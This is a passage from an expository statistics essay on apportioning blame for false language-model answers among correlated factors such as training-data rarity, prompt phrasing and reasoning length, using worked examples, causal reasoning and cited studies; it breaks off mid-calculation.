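# Apportioning blame among correlated causes of unsafe model outputs

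## Why correlated causes make blame hard to divide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes give false or harmful answers, usually with more than one suspected cause. The relevant fact may have been rare in the model's training text, the user may have worded the prompt badly, or the model may have reasoned for too little or too much time. Apportioning blame means estimating how much each suspected cause contributes to bad answers across many prompts. Statisticians have long studied this task as "relative importance", mostly for fields such as psychology and ecology that rely more on observation than experiment. The task has one correct answer if the causes occur independently, but if they tend to occur together, it has several defensible answers that can differ widely.

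Suppose a team runs a question-answering service and has graded a large batch of answers for falsity, from 0 (accurate) to 10 (wholly false). The team can make only one repair. It could add documents on obscure subjects to the training data, rewrite the prompts, or change the reasoning budget, which limits how many tokens (word fragments) the model generates while reasoning. For every answer, the team measures three suspected causes, or factors. *Rarity* is how seldom the relevant fact occurs in the training data, on a log scale where rarer facts score higher. *Phrasing* is how strongly the prompt presupposes or invites a false answer. *Depth* is how much the model reasons before answering, measured as the log of the number of reasoning tokens.

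Researchers already publish rankings of this kind. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) ranks features of mental-health prompts by how well they predict hallucinations (plausible false statements), with prompt length and a naturalistic source at the top. *PHRBench* (2026), which predicts when a model's reasoning turns insightful, not when it turns false, attributes 20.75% of the predictive contribution to total prompt length and 8.76% to question length. But a longer question also makes the prompt longer, so reporting these shares to two decimal places means little until someone decides how to treat the overlap.

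There is strong evidence that rarity in the training data contributes to hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain that a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so it must have learned that particular fact. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked three models who wrote 9,108 academic papers, using citation counts as a stand-in for frequency in the training data. Hallucination rates were above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones.

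Phrasing can matter when it makes a question presuppose something false. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, reworded factual questions without changing their meaning and found no significant effect in any of 104 tests on 13 models. But on *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about things that do not exist, reasoning models often abstained when asked whether the thing exists and failed substantially more when asked for its meaning, date or place, which presupposes that it exists.

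The evidence on reasoning depth seems to conflict. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared right and wrong answers from three models on four benchmarks, including the trivia set TriviaQA. Depending on the benchmark, the median wrong answer came with 1.33 to 4.79 times as much generated text as the median right one. *Medmarks* (2026) reports the same tendency on medical questions. These figures might well lead the team to cut the reasoning budget. But in *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off within the same models and found that reasoning improved the recall of simple facts. Even a meaningless trace that repeated "Let me think." to the usual length raised accuracy on one benchmark from 0.206 to 0.262.

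Both findings can be true if models reason longest about the facts they would most likely get wrong anyway. Some basic statistics shows how.

### Variance, coefficients and R²

Variance measures how spread out a set of values is by averaging their squared distances from the mean. Four answers with falsity scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5, so the squared distances are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is 5. Its square root, about 2.2, is the standard deviation. Methods that divide variance among causes explain why some answers score worse than others, but not why the average score is what it is.

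Rarity, phrasing and depth are measured in different units, so the team standardises them, along with falsity, by subtracting the variable's mean from each value and dividing the result by the variable's standard deviation. Every variable then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The correlation between two variables is the average product of their standardised values. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is positive when high values of one tend to accompany high values of the other.

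A linear regression then predicts falsity from a weighted sum:

falsity = β₁·rarity + β₂·phrasing + β₃·depth + error

The best weights minimise the average squared error. Statisticians call a factor in such an equation a predictor and its weight a standardised coefficient. The coefficient is the expected change in falsity, in standard deviations, when that predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. R² is the share of the variance of falsity that the predictors jointly explain, so an R² of 0.3 leaves 70% to chance and unmeasured causes.

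### The cross term

With two predictors, x₁ and x₂, the explained part of falsity is β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Its mean is 0, so its variance is the average of its square:

average of (β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)² = β₁² + β₂² + 2·β₁·β₂·ρ

Because x₁ and x₂ are standardised, their squares each average 1 and their product averages ρ, their correlation. Falsity has a variance of 1, so the right-hand side is R².

If ρ is 0, the last term disappears and R² = β₁² + β₂², so each predictor's share of R² is its squared coefficient. Other ways of measuring importance give the same division, because a predictor's correlation with falsity equals its coefficient, and adding the predictor to the regression raises R² by its squared coefficient whether it enters first or last. Ulrike Grömping (2007), in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*, describes a "simple and unique answer" in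 this case.

If ρ is not 0, R² also includes the cross term 2·β₁·β₂·ρ. This term contains both coefficients and vanishes if either is 0, so the algebra gives no reason to assign it to one predictor rather than the other. Three predictors have three such terms, one for each pair. Correlation also makes the measures of importance disagree, because a predictor's correlation with falsity is now its own coefficient plus ρ times the other predictor's coefficient. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviews the simple measures and notes that squared correlations and squared coefficients no longer add up to R². Grömping also finds no convincing theoretical basis for any of the many measures available.

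### Two invented cases

The following numbers are invented. Rarity and reasoning depth correlate at 0.8 because models reason longer about obscure facts, and phrasing correlates with neither. In the helpful-depth case, more reasoning lowers falsity among prompts with equal rarity and phrasing.

Helpful-depth case (invented), R² = 0.298:

| Factor | Standardised coefficient | Correlation with falsity |
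|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| Phrasing | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Depth | −0.2 | +0.28 |

Deeper reasoning is correlated with more errors even though depth's coefficient is negative. Depth's correlation with falsity is its own coefficient of −0.2 plus 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 from its correlation with rarity, which makes +0.28. A team that plots falsity against reasoning length sees an upward slope and may conclude that shorter reasoning would help. If the coefficients describe real effects, cutting depth by one standard deviation would instead raise falsity by 0.2 standard deviations. Rarity's correlation with falsity (0.44) understates its coefficient (0.6) because obscure facts get extra reasoning, which prevents some of the errors.

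The squared coefficients are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.49. If the factors were uncorrelated, that sum would be R², and rarity would account for 73% of the explained variance, phrasing 18% and depth 8%. But rarity and depth usually occur together and have opposite effects on falsity, so they partly cancel. Their cross term is 2 × 0.6 × (−0.2) × 0.8 = −0.192, which lowers R² to 0.298. The division of blame depends on which factor is assigned the −0.192. If all of it goes to rarity, rarity's 0.36 shrinks to 0.168. If all of it goes to depth, depth ends up with −0.152, a negative amount of blame. Phrasing keeps its 0.09 either way because it has no cross term with the other factors.

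In the no-effect case, reasoning makes no difference once rarity and phrasing are in the equation.

No-effect case (invented), R² = 0.34:

| Factor | Standardised coefficient | Correlation with falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Phrasing | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Depth | 0 | 0.40 |

Here the cross term is 0, because one of its factors is 0, and the squared coefficients do add up to R² (0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34). The disagreement is now over how much blame depth deserves. Depth correlates with falsity more strongly than phrasing does, and in a regression by itself it would explain 0.40² = 16% of the variance, but only because it is correlated with rarity. Whether it deserves any blame depends on the causal structure. In the 2007 article, Grömping draws two causal diagrams that lead to the same regression. In one, a predictor with a coefficient of 0 is only a by-product of the other predictors,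 while in the other it is the root cause and affects the outcome entirely through them. Telling the two apart requires knowledge from outside the regression.

Real data on language models show both patterns. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) counts how often the subject of a question occurs in the training text under any name, and how often it occurs under the name used in the question. The two counts correlate because the first includes the second. Both correlate positively with accuracy in all ten models whose training text was available for counting. The paper then computes partial correlations, which measure what remains of the link between one count and accuracy after subtracting everything that the other count predicts. For questions that used the standard Wikipedia name, the name's frequency was no longer linked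 with accuracy in most models (−0.009 in Pythia-12B, much like depth in the no-effect case). In two small models the correlation became significantly negative, as low as −0.084. These effects are weak, but the sign changes in the same way as it does for depth in the helpful-depth case.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Good evidence shows that models reason longer about harder material, but the link is looser than a correlation of 0.8 implies. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.50 between the length of Gemini-3's reasoning and the spread of human judgements on the same item. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30 between reasoning length and the time people spent on visual puzzles. Neither paper measured how obscure facts are. The 0.8 is best read as a deliberately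 strong case.

The closest evidence that depth helps comes from Calderon and colleagues. Among facts that Gemini-3-Pro could reproduce when shown their original context, turning reasoning on raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular ones by 11.3. Reasoning therefore helped most where errors were most common, which is the pattern that makes a helpful factor look like a cause of errors.

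Other results link reasoning, or longer reasoning, to more errors. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) documents factual questions that models answer correctly without reasoning and wrongly with it, a pattern much less common in mathematics. Wang compared several models on the same puzzle to remove differences in puzzle difficulty, and the failed attempts still had longer traces. Some traces are probably long because the model was already failing to solve the problem. The effect of length may also be nonlinear. When Gekhman and colleagues lengthened their meaningless traces, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens on one benchmark and then declined. A single negative coefficient for depth is a plausible simplification, but it will be wrong for some models and tasks.

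### What more data can and cannot fix

Correlation between predictors causes a second difficulty, which is easy to confuse with the cross term. If obscure facts nearly always get long reasoning, the data contain few obscure facts with short reasoning, which are the cases needed to separate the two effects. Predictors are collinear when they are so strongly correlated that the data provide little information about their separate effects. A common measure of this is the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), the multiple by which correlation inflates the variance of an estimated coefficient. This R² comes from predicting that coefficient's predictor from all the others.

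For rarity and depth, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.64), or about 2.8. *FakeSpotter* (2026), a misinformation detector with 19 overlapping text features, uses the customary warning thresholds of 5 and 10, and one of its features reaches 78. The invented example's 2.8 is well below both thresholds. Even so, with 100 graded answers, the coefficient of −0.2 for helpful depth would have a standard error (its typical estimation error) of about 0.14, too large to rule out zero. With 10,000 answers, the standard error drops to about 0.014 and the sign is clear.

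More data does not shrink the cross term in the same way, because the term depends on the true coefficients and the true correlation, which estimates approach as data accumulate. A team with a billion graded answers would know very precisely that the cross term is −0.192, but would still have to decide how to assign it among the causes.

A team apportioning blame first decides what the division is for, since predicting errors and choosing a repair require different divisions. It then measures the factors and checks how strongly they correlate. If possible, it breaks the correlation by experiment, for instance by running the same questions at several reasoning budgets. Otherwise, it chooses a rule for splitting R², adapts the rule if the harm is a yes-or-no outcome or the effects are not linear, and checks for paradoxes that the shares can hide. It can compare those shares with the results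 of methods that trace outputs to parts of the prompt, components inside the model or training examples. Finally, it reports the division along with the rule and assumptions behind it.

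## Deciding which question the blame is meant to answer

Someone who asks how much reasoning length is to blame for false answers may be asking any of four questions. They may want to know whether answers with long reasoning are false more often, whether reasoning length helps predict falsity once rarity and phrasing are known, whether the team's fitted equation uses reasoning length, or whether a different reasoning budget would change how often answers are false. These questions have conflicting answers in the invented cases, so a team should pick one before it computes anything.

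In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate the questions using the logic of the null hypothesis. For each sense of importance, they define exactly what it means for a factor to have none.

### Senses of irrelevance

A factor is *marginally irrelevant* if it is statistically independent of the outcome. If depth were marginally irrelevant, falsity scores would have the same distribution at every depth. In both invented cases, depth correlates with falsity, so it is marginally relevant.

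A factor is *conditionally irrelevant* if it is independent of the outcome given all the other factors. In the no-effect case, depth is conditionally irrelevant if the error term is pure noise. Among answers with equal rarity and phrasing, reasoning length then doesn't help predict which ones are false.

*Risk-based irrelevance* is a related but more practical idea. It compares the lowest average error that a class of predictors can reach with and without the factor. For linear predictors and squared error, this means comparing R². Dropping depth leaves R² at 0.34 in the no-effect case and lowers it from 0.298 to about 0.284 in the helpful-depth case. Depth's coefficient of −0.2 is not negligible, but the drop is tiny because rarity carries most of the same information, so added predictive value is a poor guide to the size of an effect.

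The conditional and risk-based definitions usually agree, but not always. Squared error reflects only changes in the average, so it would miss a reasoning budget that made answers either perfect or wildly wrong without changing the mean score. The definitions can also disagree because of the class of predictors used. If falsity falls and then rises with reasoning length, adding the square of reasoning length as an input improves a linear predictor, even though the square contains no new information.

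*Functional irrelevance* concerns the predictor, not the data. A factor is functionally irrelevant if changing its value never changes the predictor's output. The fitted equation in the no-effect case does not use depth. But a team that had never measured rarity would fit 0.3·phrasing + 0.4·depth to the same answers, and that equation relies more on depth than on phrasing. Raskutti and colleagues also give the example of a predictor that averages two identical columns. The predictor uses both columns even though neither adds information to the other.

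A factor is *causally irrelevant* if setting it from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it, does not change the distribution of the outcome. No regression output shows this directly.

| Question about depth | Helpful-depth case (invented) | No-effect case (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Is it associated with falsity? | Yes, +0.28 | Yes, +0.40 |
| Does it add predictive value? | Yes, 0.014 of R² | No |
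| Does the fitted equation use it? | Yes, −0.2 | No |
| Would changing it change falsity? | Yes, more depth lowers falsity, if the coefficients are causal | No, if depth is a by-product of rarity |

Random assignment makes the first and last questions equivalent. If the team sets reasoning budgets by lottery and budget has no association with the outcome, then it also has no effect on the outcome, at least over the range of budgets in the lottery. Factors that are merely uncorrelated with each other give a weaker guarantee. Suppose a model answers falsely whenever the prompt and the retrieved document are in different languages, and each is independently English or French with equal probability. Neither language alone is associated with false answers, but together they completely determine whether the answer is false, so a team that screened factors one at a time would discard both.

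### Two causal diagrams behind one regression

The table's last entry depends on which of Grömping's two causal diagrams applies. In both, three predictors cause the outcome. In one diagram X₁ also causes X₂ and X₃, while in the other X₂ causes X₁ and X₃. Deleting the direct arrow from X₁ to the outcome makes the coefficient of X₁ zero in both. It is still reasonable to give X₁ a share of the blame if it is the common cause, but a share of zero looks right if X₂ is.

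The training data existed before the model began to reason, so reasoning length cannot have made a fact rare. If rarity makes the model reason longer, and the longer reasoning has no effect of its own on safety, then reasoning length is a by-product and cutting the reasoning budget would not reduce unsafe outputs.

But suppose the team had measured answer length instead of rarity and obtained the same numbers, with a coefficient of 0.5 for answer length, 0 for depth, and a correlation of 0.8 between them. Longer reasoning could well produce longer answers with more claims to get wrong. One extra standard deviation of depth would then lengthen answers by 0.8 standard deviations and raise falsity by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, whereas it had no effect in the rarity example, even though the regression results are identical.

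The exclusion property requires that a factor with a zero coefficient get a zero share. Grömping therefore finds it reasonable for prediction but unconvincing for choosing interventions. There may also be a practical reason to consider more than the coefficients. Coleman (2022), in *The Importance of Variable Importance*, points out that an indirect cause can be cheaper to change than the factor it works through, and is sometimes the only one that anyone can legally or physically change.

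### Direct and total effects

Rarity raises a related problem in the helpful-depth case because it seems to affect falsity in two ways. Its direct effect is its coefficient, 0.6. It also prompts extra reasoning, which contributes an indirect effect of 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.16. The total effect is 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44, which equals rarity's correlation with falsity because nothing else links the two in this diagram.

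The number the team needs depends on the repair. Suppose the team adds enough documents to lower rarity by one standard deviation. If the model's reasoning length is free to vary, it will reason less about those facts, and falsity will fall by 0.44. If the team holds reasoning length fixed, falsity will fall by 0.6. The first case fits a warning from Grömping, reported by Coleman, that an intervention can change the correlations among the factors and so achieve less than the original data suggested.

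Both figures assume that rarity causes the long reasoning. But the subject matter may produce the correlation, if specialist subjects are thinly documented and also require calculation. In that case, new documents would not shorten the reasoning, and the total effect of rarity would be 0.6. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could. Coleman advises letting importance shares alone guide an intervention only when nothing is known about the causal structure.

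### When causes cannot be apportioned

The calculations so far treat the effects as additive, so a misleading prompt adds the same amount of falsity whether the fact is rare or common. Without additivity, dividing blame becomes questionable. The geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) made the classic argument for this in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 article. Some psychologists took heritability, the share of a trait's variance within a population that goes with genetic differences, as a measure of how little a better environment could achieve, and Lewontin was arguing against that use.

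Lewontin holds that when causes interact, nobody can assign quantities to the causes of an individual event. Credit for a wall can be divided fairly by counting bricks if two men both lay them, but if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd. Analysis of variance, which splits the variance of an outcome among its sources, measures deviations from the average instead. In Lewontin's view this substitutes a different object of study, and the result is "local", meaning that it describes one population with its present mix of conditions.

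In a second invented example, a model gives a false answer, scored 1, if the fact is rare *and* the prompt misleads. Otherwise it gives a true answer, scored 0. Rare facts and misleading prompts occur independently, each half the time, so a quarter of the answers are false and the variance of the score is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The failure rate is 50% for rare facts and 0% for common ones. The variance between those two averages is 0.0625, so rarity accounts for a third of the total. By the same reasoning, misleading prompts account for another third. The last third comes from the interaction between the two factors and can't be assigned to either one alone.

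| Rare facts | Misleading prompts | Rarity's share of variance | Phrasing's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The model works the same way in every row, so the difference in traffic alone turns rarity from the main cause into a minor one. Lewontin also argues that removing a source of variation need not reduce the total. Moving from the first row to the last removes all variation in phrasing, yet the variance rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

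Published figures on language models are open to the same objection. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented software packages and other code hallucinations, reports that prompt identity explains 34% of the variance in outcomes and model identity explains 15%. Those shares are specific to the benchmark's prompts and its 17 models. If the models were closer to one another in ability, model identity would probably explain a smaller share, even though no individual model's behavior had changed.

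Lewontin makes an exception for additive effects. When effects are additive, differences between genotypes are the same in every environment, so the analysis can recover real functional relationships. This exception covers the coefficients in the two main invented cases, which are additive by construction. The percentages still don't carry over to other conditions, because a team that standardised its prompts would shrink phrasing's share of the variance without changing what a misleading prompt does. A small interaction in one batch doesn't establish additivity either, since Lewontin notes that a narrow range of conditions can hide a large interaction. There is already reason to doubt additivity in language models, because Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning improved recall of rare facts much more than recall of popular ones.

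Lewontin prefers the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. This table can't be built for complex human traits, because nobody can raise the same genotype in many environments. Language models make this much easier, because a team can ask the same model the same question with several phrasings and reasoning budgets and record how false the answers are for each combination, although varying rarity is harder.

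In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober replied by asking when it makes sense to divide responsibility among causes. It does in Newtonian physics. If gravity and an electrical force both act on a particle, each would produce a definite acceleration alone, and the two add up to the actual acceleration. A single plant's height can't be divided this way between its genes and its environment, because a plant with genes and no environment has no height at all. This remains true even if genetic and environmental effects are additive. One can still ask whether genetic or environmental differences contributed more to the variation in height across a field of plants.

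The same distinction is useful for chatbots. A model gives no answer without a prompt, so if an answer has a falsity score of 8, we can't meaningfully divide those points between the model and the prompt, but we can ask how much lower the score would have been with a neutral prompt. In *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006), the philosopher Robert Northcott likewise separates the single case, where the causes are entangled, from the population, where one factor may well be responsible for more of the variation. But Northcott argues in a later article that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring the strength of causes even in populations.

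### Why preventable fractions can exceed 100%

A team choosing a repair might count failures instead of using variance. The preventable fraction of a factor is the share of failures that would disappear if the factor were removed. Suppose 250 of 1,000 prompts from the first row of the table produce false answers. Making every rare fact common would prevent all 250 failures, and so would rewording every misleading prompt. Each factor therefore has a preventable fraction of 100%, and the two add up to 200%.

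The arithmetic is correct, because every failure needed both causes and so counts once for each. Epidemiologists know this situation well. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) retells the case of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed, blames the diet. Both the genes and the corn are necessary, and Rothman and Greenland see no reasonable way to allocate part of the causation to either.

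Overlap also occurs when neither cause is strictly necessary. In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical figures, 12 in 100,000 people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer each year, compared with 3 in 100,000 who only drink and 4 in 100,000 who only smoke. Among people who do both, smoking is then responsible for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%, and drinking for 8 of the 12, or 67%. These shares add up to 142%, and with more interacting causes the total has no upper limit. Causes also overlap when one acts through another. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* notes that smoking and diet do part of their damage through blood pressure and cholesterol.

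People are still strongly tempted to force the total to 100%. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, traces this temptation through decades of public health research. In 1981 Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a famous table of the causes of cancer deaths whose best estimates added up to 97%, although they knew that such fractions overlap. A 1985 version carried nearly the same estimates but gave the total as "200 or more". The mistake matters because it leads people to treat causes as competing for shares of the blame. A team that takes "rarity, 100%" to mean that phrasing has no share would overlook a repair that works just as well and may take far fewer resources. The opposite mistake is to add up the benefits of both repairs and expect them to prevent 500 failures, when together they prevent 250.

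Shares of blame can total exactly 100% if they are assigned to combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this by weighting whole causal mechanisms, each a set of factors that together suffice for the disease. In the second invented example, the mechanism "rare fact plus misleading prompt" would receive the full 100%, which is accurate but doesn't help in choosing between the two repairs.

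Preventable fractions and shares of variance can disagree completely. In the last row of the table, every prompt is misleading, perhaps because the company wraps each question in the same bad template. Phrasing then explains none of the variance, even though fixing the template would prevent every failure. Krieger quotes a similar example from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose: if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies would lead us to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. The preventable fraction is clearly the better guide for choosing a repair, if the team has the causal structure right.

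### One bad answer and many

A user harmed by a particular answer wants to know what caused that answer. Some research on language models also examines individual cases. *AgentHallu* (2026) is a benchmark in which an evaluator model reads the record of one agent's run, decides whether it contains a hallucination and, if so, identifies the earliest step responsible. Each judgment concerns a single run, so it does not involve variance across a population.

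*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before that cause becomes decisive. Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) applies this to an election. After a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority is already decisive and has responsibility 1. After an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/6. These numbers are not shares of a fixed total, since the six decisive voters' responsibilities add up to 6. By the same rule, if an answer is false only because a rare fact and a misleading prompt occur together, each cause has responsibility 1.

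We cannot tell from population figures which pattern holds for a given answer. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts of causal and preventive interdependence*, show this with two patients and two exposures, but two questions put to a chatbot work as well. Suppose the model gets the first question wrong if the fact is rare or the prompt misleads, and the second only if both are true. Either condition alone then produces one wrong answer, and both together produce two. Now suppose the first question fails exactly when the fact is rare, and the second exactly when the prompt misleads. The failure rates are the same, yet only the first case includes a wrong answer that needed both causes. Rerunning each question under each condition would distinguish the two cases, though this is rarely possible with patients.

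### Statistical shares and responsibility

Fault also depends on what people could have known and done, and on what they had a duty to do, so even a correct causal share does not establish who is at fault. If rarity in the training data turns out to account for most of the false outputs, whoever assembled that data does not necessarily owe most of the damages.

Chockler and Halpern build the first of these into a separate quantity, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should expect to bear given what the agent knows. In Chockler's example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of them knows which. The man with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. Similarly, a user who unknowingly words a prompt badly may be causally decisive but only slightly to blame.

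Courts sometimes have to divide liability. In *Causal Comparisons*, the legal scholar Robert Strassfeld examines whether they could do so by comparing causes. He begins with the several meanings of the claim that one cause was more important than another, an ambiguity that a regression coefficient does not remove.

Moral responsibility need not sum to 100% either. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that developers, users and institutions all bear responsibility for what a model produces, though not equally, and that sharing it does not dilute it. One of its examples is an institution that allows generated text in consequential work with no means of verifying it. A regression on that institution's own outputs would attribute none of the variance to the missing check, because it was missing every time.

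## Measuring the factors and checking how strongly they are correlated

Every method of dividing blame starts from a table with one row per answer and one column per factor. Errors in measuring the factors can shift blame from one to another, and adding more answers does not correct them. In the running example, depth is the easiest factor to measure, though it is the hardest to interpret. Rarity is usually the hardest to measure because most companies keep their training data private.

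### Counting how rare a fact is

A team that has the training text can count how often something is mentioned in it. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, did this for OLMo, a family of models with a fully public training corpus. Indexing its 7.4 trillion tokens took 16 large machines seven days. They then counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products under all their names, except ambiguous ones, because a search for "us" as a name for the United States, for instance, would also find the pronoun.

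What to count is less obvious. In the 3.6-billion-token corpus of *LMEnt* (2025), hyperlinks mark only 115 million of the 400 million mentions of entities, and software that recognises names and resolves references such as pronouns has to find the rest. The theory of Kalai and colleagues concerns how often a particular fact appears, which can differ from how often an entity is mentioned. A famous person can have an obscure birthday, for example. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) approximates a fact's frequency by counting the sentences that mention both of its entities. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it would count a sentence about a film festival in Paris, France as a statement that Paris is the capital.

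The name used in the question can also affect whether the answer is correct. In a preliminary test, Nishida and colleagues replaced a subject's standard name with another of its names, and 23.7% of the question pairs had one right answer and one wrong answer. Pythia-12B correctly said that David Guetta was a DJ but said that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, was an actor. A count that pools all of a subject's names would make both questions look equally easy.

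Rarity is measured on a log scale, and zero has no logarithm, so Nishida and colleagues dropped every question whose subject or name had a count of zero. This left 4,284 of 30,560 questions for the Pythia models. Dropping the zeros is defensible, because a zero can mean either that the name never occurs or that the software missed it, but it discards the rarest facts. Adding one to every count keeps those facts, but it also treats facts the software missed as rare.

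If the corpus is closed, the team needs a stand-in for mention counts, most often Wikipedia page views. Mozafari and colleagues were able to check page views against true counts. The rank correlation averaged 0.76 across the five types of entity, but only 0.10 among the 200 least-mentioned entities of each type, and it was about zero for people and places in that group. The 0.76 is probably too high for ordinary use, because the study kept only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned entities of each type and left out the middle. The 0.10 may be low partly because correlations within a narrow range tend to be low. Even so, page views still seem to separate famous subjects from obscure ones, but not to rank the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues compare the top and bottom fifths of pages by views, which is therefore safer than a regression that treats every difference in page views as a difference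 in rarity.

Different measures of an entity's popularity can be only weakly correlated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three measures for 35,868 entities: page views, frequency in a sample of Wikipedia articles, and the number of facts in a database that point to the entity. The pairwise correlations, on log scales, were 0.26, 0.34 and 0.41. ESPN and Dell Technologies, for example, each had at least 15 facts pointing to them but occurred only once in the sampled text.

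Another option is to prompt the model to compare how popular entities are. When the larger OLMo model did this for pairs of entities, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.31 with true counts among the least-mentioned entities, about three times as strongly as page views did. But the model's comparisons probably draw on the same knowledge as its answers, so errors in this measure could be correlated with the falsity of those answers, which is worse than random noise.

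### Rating how a prompt is worded

The team can have people or another model rate how strongly each prompt presupposes or invites a false answer. Raters should not see the answers, because a prompt looks more misleading to someone who knows that it misled. They also need to know the subject. If a question asks when a minor novelist won a prize that the novelist never won, few raters will notice the false presupposition. Raters will therefore tend to underrate how misleading the prompts about rare facts are, and the team will blame rarity for some of the errors that phrasing caused.

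Controlled variants avoid this problem because the team writes a neutral and a leading version of each question, and so knows which phrasing each prompt uses. The two versions should differ in nothing else. This is hard to achieve, because adding a presupposition makes the prompt longer, and a different name may be rarer or more common.

The measure should also cover instructions that the user never sees. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, asked four small models about invented people, companies and places, so any specific answer was a hallucination. Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated 87% of the time under a hidden instruction to answer with a single short phrase, 27% with no instruction, and never when instructed to answer only if it knew the answer. A team that rated only the user's question would miss this effect, and a team that used the same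 hidden instruction throughout couldn't measure it.

### What reasoning length measures

Reasoning tokens are easy to count, but unless the token budget is fixed, the number a model uses depends partly on the question, so the count doesn't measure reasoning depth separately from the question. In *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026), output length correlated with a logic problem's complexity at 0.65 when the correct verdict was "true" and 0.62 when it was "false". *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that token counts mainly track how hard a puzzle is.

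*Performative Thinking?* (2025) disputes that explanation. Reasoning length seemed to follow complexity for mazes that resembled the training mazes, but the correlation vanished for less similar ones. The paper concludes that length reflects distance from the training data. If this also holds for the facts in the running example, it would explain why rarity and depth occur together, although mazes are very different from trivia questions.

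The same answer length can also mean different things in different models. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% among fairly short answers and fell to 44.4% among the longest, while accuracy barely changed with length for QwQ and Qwen3. A team that pools several models should therefore at least standardise depth within each model, and preferably estimate a separate coefficient for each model.

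Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, let eight model configurations choose their own reasoning length on four benchmarks. The correlation between length and accuracy averaged −0.59, but the 32 correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.87. All three positive ones came from the same model at its lowest reasoning setting, where more thinking may still have helped. Chen and colleagues first averaged accuracy within five groups of answers, which removed most of the noise and made the correlations much stronger than they would be across individual answers. Squaring −0.59 therefore would not give the share of variance in individual answers' accuracy that length explains.

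Two papers propose better measures of effort. Chen and colleagues compute the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until its last layers, and this share correlated with accuracy at +0.69. Computing it requires access to the model's internals, and its value still depends on how the model responds to the question. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) objects that total length also depends on verbosity and sampling settings, and defines a problem's difficulty as the least reasoning the model needs to answer correctly. This measure is useful for studying wasted reasoning, but it would be a poor predictor of false answers because its definition already uses whether the answer was correct.

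The team should record both the token budget it allowed and the number of tokens the model used. The budget is the natural variable to change in an experiment because the team can set it.

### How noise in one measure shifts blame to another

A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects the true quantity rather than noise. Suppose that in the no-effect case the team's rarity score has a reliability of 0.7 and its noise is random. The noise then multiplies every correlation that involves rarity by √0.7, or about 0.837. Rarity's correlation with falsity falls from 0.50 to 0.418, and its correlation with depth from 0.8 to 0.669. Depth's correlation with falsity stays at 0.40.

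Phrasing is uncorrelated with the other two factors and can be left out of the calculation. The coefficients of rarity and depth are then:

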